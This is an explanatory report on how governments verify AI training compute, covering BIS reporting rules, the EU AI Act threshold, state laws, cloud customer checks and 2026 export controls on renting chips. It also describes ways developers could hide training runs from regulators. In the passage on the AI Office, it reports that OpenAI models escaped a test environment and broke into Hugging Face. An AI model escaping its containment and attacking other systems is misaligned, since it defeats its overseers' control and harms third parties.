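BIS, the export control agency, began by sending a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as likely developers. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would email BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

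The draft settled some ambiguities in how to count operations. Chips usually multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, and BIS specified that this counted as two operations. Without that convention, two companies could report totals for the same run that differed by a factor of two. BIS also excluded "sparsity", a technique that raises a chip's advertised speed by skipping zeros. The draft didn't specify a number format. It defined training to include both the initial run and later fine-tuning, but didn't specify whether a company had to add the stages together.

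BIS also changed the definition of a cluster, dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data center and raising the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits per second. Google's run across four American regions used far slower links. Under the draft, two sites with 60,000 H100s each would count as two clusters, both below the threshold, even if they trained one model over such links.

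If an answer was incomplete, BIS would ask for a new one within 14 days, but the proposal described no way to check whether a complete answer was true. The Defense Production Act allows inspection of a company's records and premises and testimony under oath. BIS cited that passage but did not propose to use those powers routinely. A company that had never filed would not have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing to report. That duty applied only after a first filing and ended after seven quarters without activity. To catch a developer that did not report, BIS would have needed a tip, a cluster report from someone else or its own intelligence.

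The public would have learned little from the survey, because the law makes answers confidential. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It cited a public tally by researchers at Epoch AI to support its statement that 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use", although it had been collecting developers' own answers since January.

The rule never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on January 20, 2025. The Defense Production Act remains in force, so a later administration could demand such reports again.

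Trump's own order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, has no compute threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs agencies to identify "covered frontier models" using a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then volunteer a model for up to 30 days of government examination before they give it to other trusted partners. The research service warned that coverage could have gaps if major developers declined. Officials can test a model without knowing how much compute went into it, but they have to know that the model exists and get access to it, and a run still in progress has no finished model to test.

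### Europe's presumption at 10^25

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause harm on a large scale, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a run at tens of millions of euros. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

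Under the Act, the provider (the company that places a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a law firm's guide, explains that the provider should estimate a large run's total compute before the run begins. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notification among the duties for models classified as posing systemic risk, along with others such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

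In guidelines of July 2025 the Commission described two ways to count. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × share of that speed achieved

The earlier example of 2,900 H100s reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days used this calculation. The second method, used above for Covenant-72B, estimates compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that method, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens also takes about 10^25 FLOP.

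A provider may use other methods if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. It could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 for a run that was slightly over the threshold. The total is also cumulative, so splitting the training into stages does not reduce it. This matters more than in 2023 because developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

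An inspector can check the two methods against each other. The Act also requires providers to document their model's training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption, and to give it to the Commission on request. At about 4 megawatts, the 100-day run above would use roughly 10 gigawatt-hours. If the provider declared only a fifth of the run's FLOP but the electricity records for those chips showed 10 gigawatt-hours, it would have to explain the difference. However, all the figures come from the provider, and a large data center's electricity bill covers many jobs, so the check works best against careless accounting or clumsy lies.

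### What the Commission has checked

The duty to notify took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. During that year its AI Office, which oversees these models, held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require changes and order a model off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

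The office used the new powers within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the EU authorities, dates the first formal requests to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He had found the supervision very cooperative until then. He writes that the requests showed the office now expected providers to have checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk. Providers with models already in that category received extra questions.

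The requests were mostly about matters other than compute. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which dates them to August 29, describes one set on safety, security and outside evaluations, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in the dialogues. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report from October, says instead that the answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, concerned safety and security. Both report that the Commission had not named the recipients. It was still reviewing the replies in October and had not announced any breach.

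The Commission has been equally discreet about notifications. Neither its explanation of the enforcement powers nor its July 30 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), names a provider that has notified it or mentions a disputed notification. This is partly because the Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires officials to keep the documentation they obtain confidential, including trade secrets. A provider may well regard its compute total as a trade secret, since competitors could use it to estimate the provider's costs and methods.

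If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert it to models that may qualify, though the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. Employees and contractors can report anonymously through a secure inbox, and an engineer may know how long a run took and on how many chips. Companies that build products on a provider's model can also complain if they suspect a breach, but they see only the finished model and could hardly estimate the FLOP used to train it.

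The power to test a model has a similar limit. An evaluator with full access to the weights can count the parameters, but that count doesn't depend on how much data the model was trained on. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes ten times as much compute as training it on 2 trillion. To learn the total compute, the AI Office would need the training logs and some assurance that they were complete.

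This would be demanding work for the European Commission's small AI Office. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. An incident in July 2026 also raised doubts about how much companies tell the office without being asked. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post", according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Unlike a break-in, an undeclared training run leaves no victim to raise the alarm.

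### What an independent check would take

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how a government could confirm that a data center had not trained a model above an agreed limit. Scher and Thiergart assume the adversary is a well-funded state, which is harder to catch than a company under EU law, but they expect many of the methods to work for domestic rules too.

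"Compute accounting" is a proposed, more detailed version of the comparison that Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020. A data center would keep a register of every job its chips perform. Inspectors would verify samples, for instance by rerunning part of a declared job on machines that both sides trust, and then add up the chip-hours they could not verify. The data center would pass if those chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

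Inspectors would find it harder to rule out a training run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a larger cluster, even though larger sites are easier to find from above. At a fifth of peak 8-bit speed, such a run takes about 7 million H100-hours. A cluster of 20,000 H100s supplies 43 million H100-hours in 90 days, so inspectors would have to account for 84% of those hours to rule out a run of that size. Colossus 2 supplies the equivalent of 3.2 billion in the same period, so they would have to account for 99.8%.

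Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed would need years of research before anyone could use them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) also lists verifying computing workloads as an unsolved problem. But Scher and Thiergart also argued that access can often replace technology. They wrote that inspectors could visit and count chips immediately if governments agreed, and they expected whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work for a wide range of claims. The AI Office already has a whistleblower channel. The enforcement tools it has announced do not include routine inspections of data centers, which would give its staff something to compare a provider's figures with.

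### California and New York

California and New York adopted the American threshold of 10^26 after the federal government abandoned it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles the question BIS had left open. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. All developers above the compute threshold must report serious safety incidents.

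SB 53 uses compute only to decide who is covered and does not require developers to report their totals, so the state has no figure to check unless it asks for one in an investigation. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. The lack of a reported figure may matter little for the companies with the most duties, because nobody doubts that the best-known laboratories train very large models. But a less prominent developer could decide that it was just below the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the state would have trouble showing otherwise. Revenue is far easier to establish, since accountants and tax authorities already examine it.

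New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same pattern, and lawmakers later amended it to match California's law more closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Its main duties begin on January 1, 2027, so New York has not yet had occasion to test a developer's compute count under the Act. Neither California nor the Commission nor the US government has announced an independent check of a compute figure.

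### What the public can work out

Anyone outside these authorities depends on estimates, most of which come from Epoch AI. When a developer has published the inputs, Epoch's researchers use the same two calculations as the Commission's guidelines. Meta published them in 2024 for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also stated that training took 30.84 million H100-hours, with the chips running at about 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Those figures give 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more. The two results are close enough to be good evidence that Meta's figures are consistent with each other, although every input came from Meta.

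Developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, rarely publish any of these numbers. Epoch then estimates training compute from executives' remarks, the chips a company is known to have, its prices or the model's scores on standard tests. Estimating from test scores assumes the developer turned compute into performance about as efficiently as its competitors, so it will overestimate the compute of an unusually efficient developer.

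Epoch grades its estimates by confidence. It expects the best to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, the middle group within a factor of 10 and the most speculative within a factor of about 30. If it put a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP with an error of up to a factor of 10, the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24, below the European threshold, to 5 × 10^26, well above the American one. Such an estimate helps show how the industry is growing, but it could not prove that a particular company had failed to notify.

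The largest runs are probably missing from the republished list described earlier. Its top entry is still Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. SpaceXAI has since built Colossus 2, which could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days if every chip worked on it at the speed assumed above. The company and its rivals may have trained much larger models without publishing enough for anyone to estimate their size.

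### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's announcements of two pauses after the Hugging Face break-in tested how much outsiders can confirm. In August 2026 it said it had stopped part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. In September it announced a broader pause in training its most capable models, which also covered evaluations and uses in which those models operate software tools.

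Satellite images could not confirm either one, since OpenAI could move chips from training to inference without changing how a site looks. Even a drop in power use would be hard to interpret. At the usual 60–80% of capacity, the Abilene site would average about 490 to 660 megawatts, and OpenAI could have switched off chips drawing 150 megawatts without leaving that range. Detailed power measurements taken inside the site might distinguish training from other work, but outsiders don't have them.

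The reporting laws would not have helped much. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission when a run reaches or will reach the threshold, but not when they stop. The Commission could have asked OpenAI for records, but it has not said that it did. Under the abandoned BIS rule, a two-week pause could have begun and ended between quarterly filings. The cloud companies that supply OpenAI's chips might have noticed a fall in use, though they too would have had to tell one kind of job from another.

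The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's announcement of the pause. The announcement was somewhat credible, because a pause sets a company back against its competitors and many employees would know if the claim were false. But these reasons do not show how much training stopped, or whether OpenAI kept working on a model it did not count among its most capable.

In September Anthropic promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. To confirm a pause, these evaluators would need the job records of every cluster the company owns or rents, and invoices from its cloud providers to check that no cluster was missing. Evaluators who could only test models would learn how a finished model behaves, but not which models the company was training.

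## Rules for cloud providers to identify their customers

Cloud companies record how many chips a developer rents and for how long in order to bill for them. Officials could compare these records with what the developer reports, but the records are useful only if the cloud company knows who the customer is. The American attempt to make cloud companies identify their customers began as a measure against hackers.

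### An order against cyberattacks

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. It described foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, and moved to other servers before investigators could obtain records. Foreign resellers, who rent capacity from an American company and rent it out again, made the hackers harder to trace. O'Brien (2021), Trump's national security adviser, called this a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

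The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records of their names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. It applied to "infrastructure as a service", meaning the rental of processing power, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. The order didn't mention AI, but this definition covers both a small server that hosts a website and a cluster of 10,000 AI chips.

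The department missed the deadline by two and a half years. It asked for public comments in September 2021 but did not publish a proposed rule until January 2024.

### A proposal for AI

Shortly before that, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed customer checks designed for AI. The US government would set a compute threshold to cover the development of the riskiest models and adjust it over time. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones. The government would need enough expertise to design and enforce the scheme with industry, and would have to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

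Under Trump's order, providers would have to identify every foreign customer, including someone who rents one small server. Egan and Heim wanted to spare developers not working on the most advanced AI, which would let providers concentrate on a few very large customers. They also thought customer checks could control AI development more precisely than existing proposals. A provider can cut off one customer and keep serving the rest, but an exporter can't take back a chip it has sold.

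Executive Order 14110, issued the same month, added AI to the Commerce Department's unfinished work on these rules. It directed the department to make cloud providers report large AI training runs by foreign customers. It also directed the department to extend the identity checks to foreign resellers.

### What the proposed rule required

The Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposed rule on January 29, 2024, under the same title as Trump's order. The rule would apply to every American company that offered infrastructure as a service, including resellers. The department estimated that it would cover between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher figure included every telecommunications reseller in the country, because any of them might also resell cloud services.

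Providers would ask all new customers for a name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would have to verify identities only for foreign customers and foreign "beneficial owners", meaning individuals who own at least 25% of a customer or exercise "substantial control" over it. Five foreign investors with 20% each would all fall below the ownership test. The proposed rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, also counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, whatever their nationality.

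A provider would need a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. It could choose its own methods of verification, with or without documents, and decide in advance when to refuse a customer or close an account. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify every year that its procedures met the rule.

American providers could do business only with foreign resellers that ran similar checks. If a reseller did not run them and did not correct the problem, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days. If the department asked for a reseller's written procedures, the provider would have to supply them within ten days. These procedures describe how a reseller checks its customers but do not name them, so the American provider would not routinely learn who the customers were.

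Providers would separately have to report, within 15 days, any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. A foreign reseller would send its report to the American provider within 15 days, and the provider would pass it to the department within 30 days of the transaction. Each report would identify the customer and its owners and give the training run's estimated number of operations, its expected start and end dates, and information about the chips. An American company that invested in a foreign developer and paid partly in cloud credits would also have to report if it had reason to believe the developer would use the credits for such a run.

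The draft did not say how many operations made a model count as large, because the department planned to publish the technical criteria later and update them. The duty to report depended on the provider's "knowledge", which included awareness of a high probability, and a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. But the draft did not require any particular method of detecting training. Providers would only have to describe to the department whatever method they used.

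### Objections and replies

The proposal included replies to 21 comments on the department's 2021 notice. Those comments came before the AI provisions and were mostly about identity checks.

Some commenters thought the checks would fail because capable hackers would know how to avoid them. The department recorded this objection but did not answer it directly. The commenters' description of existing practice made the objection somewhat more plausible. They said providers collected no standard set of information before opening an account, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. A hacker could supply both without revealing much.

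Most commenters who discussed costs expected them to be substantial. The department responded by letting providers fit their procedures to their size and risks, and by letting American resellers adopt the procedures of the company that supplied them. It also dropped the requirement in Trump's order to record national identification numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome. It estimated that the checks would cost the whole industry between about $78,000 and $71.5 million a year. It assumed a manager would need about 20 minutes, at a cost of $39, to collect and verify the information for each new account. That may be enough time to check someone renting a website server, but it is hardly enough to check a company renting thousands of AI chips through a chain of intermediaries.

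Others wanted exemptions for providers that followed good security practices, while opponents argued that exemptions would defeat the rule's purpose. The department favored the exemptions, though exempt providers would still have had to report training runs. It also agreed with commenters that foreign subsidiaries of American providers should not count as American providers. The rule would therefore apparently not have covered a subsidiary that owned a data center abroad and rented it out directly.

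Commenters worried that the department's proposed power to restrict accounts from particular countries or customers would drive foreign customers to non-American clouds. The department replied that officials would have to consider the competitive damage before using this power. But foreign customers who dislike identity checks can leave even if the department never restricts anyone. To address this, Egan and Heim proposed similar rules in other countries, which the American rule could not establish on its own.

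### A rule that stalled

Comments on the proposal closed on April 29, 2024. AGORA's copy of the text, collected on March 18, 2025, still lists it as a proposal, which is its last confirmed status. Providers had no duties under it then, more than four years after Trump's order.

By then the proposal had also lost part of its legal basis. The checks on direct foreign customers came from Executive Order 13984 of 2021, but the training reports and the duties for foreign resellers came from Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. A presidential message to Congress that year, *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, still listed the 2021 order among those dealing with the cyber emergency. The department could therefore have completed the original identity checks, but would have needed new authority for the parts about AI. The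 US licensing rule of November 2026 on rented chips is a separate measure.

### What a provider can observe

Cloud companies know a good deal about their customers' work even when no law requires them to. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers can learn without reading customers' code or data, drawing on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers.

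Identity is the least reliable part of what providers know about their customers. Providers hold names, billing addresses, payment details and records of where and when people log in, but customers can fake much of this. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably verify the customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model, because there are few enough of them to examine each one closely. They pointed to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners.

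Providers know the number of chip-hours much more accurately, since they need it for the bill and customers can hardly alter it. It gives an upper limit on the computation. Suppose a customer rents 4,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5.76 million chip-hours. At each chip's peak 8-bit speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, the customer could perform at most:

5.76 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^15 = about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

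If the chips achieve a fifth of that speed, the total is about 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider can therefore rule out a training run on these chips at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it can't tell from the bill alone whether the customer passed the European threshold of 10^25. The customer might also have divided the chips among several small training runs, or used them to answer queries.

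To distinguish training a model from serving it to the public, the provider can look at how the chips behave. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. Chips that serve a model receive queries and send back answers, and their workload usually rises and falls with demand. Many providers already record power use and network traffic to keep their equipment running well, and some also record how busy each chip and its memory are.

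Heim and colleagues cited a study that used such measurements from more than 3,000 jobs at MIT to identify, with 95% accuracy, which of ten kinds of AI model was running. They doubted that this would carry over to commercial clouds, because researchers in most such studies ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, while real customers use many kinds of software and hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high, because a provider that wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 harmless jobs would report 50 innocent customers to the government.

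A customer can also disguise a training run, for instance by adding irregular pauses or unnecessary network traffic. This would probably make the run slower and more expensive, but a customer with a strong reason to hide might accept that. Heim and colleagues compared it to "structuring" in banking, where criminals split a large payment into small ones to avoid automatic reports. A developer could similarly rent from several providers, none of which would see the total compute used unless they combined their records.

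Reinforcement learning has probably made it harder since 2024 to tell training from inference, because part of the training consists of running inference to generate the model's attempts at a task. A provider that expects the steady pattern of earlier training runs could misclassify a reinforcement learning run.

A provider that does not read a customer's code or data can't tell which model the customer is training, what data the model learns from, or whether the customer has tested it for dangerous abilities. It can shut down the customer's account, but it can't block one model and leave the customer's other work alone. Heim and colleagues suggested that "confidential computing", which builds on the secure enclaves and attestation described earlier, might one day let customers prove such facts about their models without revealing anything else. They proposed that, in the meantime, providers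 ask large customers to declare what they are doing, compare the declarations with the measurements, and investigate unclear cases.

### One customer behind a reseller

These facts can end up with different companies. In a hypothetical case, a foreign developer wants to train a model without being identified. It hires a small software company in another country, which rents the 4,000 H100s from a foreign reseller. The reseller gets them from an American cloud provider.

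| Party | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| American provider | The reseller's identity, the chip-hours, power use and network traffic | Who rents from the reseller |
| Foreign reseller | The software company's name, address, owners, bank account and logins, and the size of its order | Whom the software company works for |
| Software company | The developer's identity and the terms of their contract | Perhaps what the developer will do with the model |
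| Developer | The model, the data and the purpose | Nothing relevant |

The American provider can see that the chips are probably training a large model, but it knows only the reseller. The reseller knows its own customer but may not have the technical measurements that show this. Together, their records could link the run to the software company. The 2024 proposal would have moved some of this information along the chain by requiring the reseller to verify its customer and report any large training run it knew of.

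Suppose the software company's two founders each own half of it and supply genuine identity documents. The reseller checks them correctly, and the Commerce Department receives a report that names only the company and its founders. The developer owns no shares, so the 25% test does not reveal it. A contract might give it "substantial control", but the department was still asking the public what that phrase should mean. The proposed rule did cover training on behalf of a foreign person. But the reseller could not report a developer it did not know about, unless it didn't know because it had ignored signs of the arrangement.

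The size of the bill might be such a sign. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would be $11.5 million, a surprising amount for a small software company. A thorough investigator would ask where the money came from and might find the contract. The proposed rule required a "means and source of payment", but its examples were card numbers, account numbers and similar identifiers. The software company's own bank account would have satisfied it, even if the developer had deposited the money there the day before.

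### Developers with their own data centers

A developer that trains on its own chips in its own data center, as Google and SpaceXAI can, has no cloud provider to check it. The proposed rule covered accounts that providers open for customers, so a company's use of its own chips would not have triggered a report. Heim and colleagues argued that oversight should cover these companies too, even if they describe their computing as internal. But the developer would then keep the records used to examine it, and an official would have to inspect its data center or find other evidence to verify those records.

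Developers that rent compute do not always have an independent provider either. In 2024, Heim and colleagues noted that OpenAI worked closely with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. A cloud company that has invested in a developer, or depends on it for much of its revenue, loses money if it reports a violation and regulators stop the work. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to use the older Colossus site, where its provider is SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. SpaceXAI may have less reason to protect Anthropic, but Anthropic also has more reason to keep the details of its work from SpaceXAI.

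## The US rule of November 2026 on renting out AI chips

The stalled proposal on customer checks would have placed duties directly on cloud companies. In November 2026 the US government tried to reach some of the same customers through its export controls on chips. Until then it had enforced those controls mainly against sales and shipments. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent one in a Malaysian data center and use it over the internet.

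### Why renting did not count as exporting

BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the customer submits work and receives the results, but the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology.

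Another gap was that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies might still buy advanced chips, which could no longer be sent to China. BIS closed it in October 2023 by requiring a licence for chips "to or for" any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explained. But a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could apparently still buy chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

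Trade patterns suggest this became a large business. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of the rise to data centers built to sell computing power to China. Smuggling probably accounted for some of the imports too, though it was less attractive while renting seemed to be legal. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity abroad before the November rule. This fits the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's data center capacity served the Chinese market.

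The evidence that Chinese companies used rented chips for training is weaker. The 2023 CNAS paper relied on a press report about one company, and that report didn't establish where the provider was. Import figures and capacity estimates don't show how many of the chips were used to train models and how many to answer queries.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Close allies would have been exempt, and many other countries could have expected approval up to a national cap. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) per customer per year, about 1,700 H100s, would have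 needed no licence.

The Diffusion Rule affected renting mostly through its controls on model weights. A cloud company that trained an advanced model for a foreign customer would usually have to send the customer the finished weights, which could require a separate licence. The law firm Faegre Drinker noted that the rule also gave American cloud providers guidance on spotting this risk when they trained models for US subsidiaries of foreign companies.

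Nvidia and other companies objected immediately. Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice president, said the rule would control technology already found in gaming computers and weaken American competitiveness, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

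BIS issued guidance instead. If a cloud provider obtained chips to train models for a company based in China, suppliers were to treat this as a "red flag", a warning sign that the work might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* adds that a foreign company that trained such models could end up on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. The guidance gave suppliers a reason to ask questions but did not generally require a licence for commercial training.

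Congress considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS clearer power to restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through cloud services. The bill had BIS's support and some backing from both parties, but it had not become law by November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the controls on direct sales to China. It had previously presumed that it would deny licences for Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS would consider each application on its merits if the chip was below 21,000 TPP and met a limit on memory speed. Exports of a product to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The exporter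 also had to certify that the Chinese recipient would use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and had to list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The January rule required an independent American laboratory to test a sample of each shipment to confirm the chips' performance. It required no independent test of the recipient's KYC procedures, though BIS said it would routinely check relevant parts of the exporter's certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate.

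The rule also left Chinese companies facing oddly different restrictions in different places. A Chinese company could now apply to import H200s into China with some prospect of approval, but BIS would still presume denial if it wanted to own the same chips in Malaysia. It apparently needed no licence to rent them there from someone else.

### The limit of 12 million TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule in mid-November. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated November 15, though most law firms give November 16. The press release described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement within the government. The release came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned amid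 a scandal linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that US authorities were investigating.

The interim final rule took effect on November 19, but BIS is accepting comments and may revise it. It also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips manufactured abroad.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the center will give certain companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A "significant volume" is more than 12 million TPP in total.

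TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the result is the same. National Law Review estimated how much hardware exceeds the limit:

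| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

To compare this with the thresholds for training runs, TPP has to be converted back into operations. For 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second

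At 40% of that speed, the chips perform 3 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second. They would need about 386 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach the American one of 10^26. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips for research or a modest service, but far too few to train a leading model. BIS also wanted to restrict running advanced models, which takes fewer chips than training them.

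A limit on capacity is easier to apply than a limit on the size of a training run. A data center operator knows from the contract how many chips a customer rents, and it doesn't need to know how heavily the customer uses them or what they compute. But an outsider could not detect 758 H100s, which would draw only about 1.2 megawatts. In its guidance of May 2025, BIS had directed exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts.

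The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A digital link counts, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading one customer's chips over several connected buildings. The rule is less clear when the customer links the sites itself. A company could rent 750 H100s from each of 20 unrelated operators, just below the limit at every site. If it coordinated them with a method like DiLoCo and lost no efficiency, the 15,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 19 days. BIS might argue that the sites were linked, but the operators might not know about each other.

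The law firms also describe the total differently. According to WilmerHale, BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at a site. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the total for each customer group. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s in the same building, they would exceed the limit together but not separately.

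The rule does not cover chips in the United States, because they have not been exported. As National Law Review points out, it therefore does not apply to a Chinese company that rents from a US data center. The customer checks proposed in 2024 would have required the provider to identify that company.

### Which customers count

The basic test is where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese, as it did under the 2023 rule. Law firms differ slightly on how many countries are embargoed, with Katten naming 24 and others counting 22.

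BIS explained that the new rule may also require a licence when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This would cover the earlier example of a small software company that rents chips for a hidden developer, if the developer were Chinese. Read literally, it could also cover a European developer that trains a model on rented chips and supplies it to a Chinese retailer.

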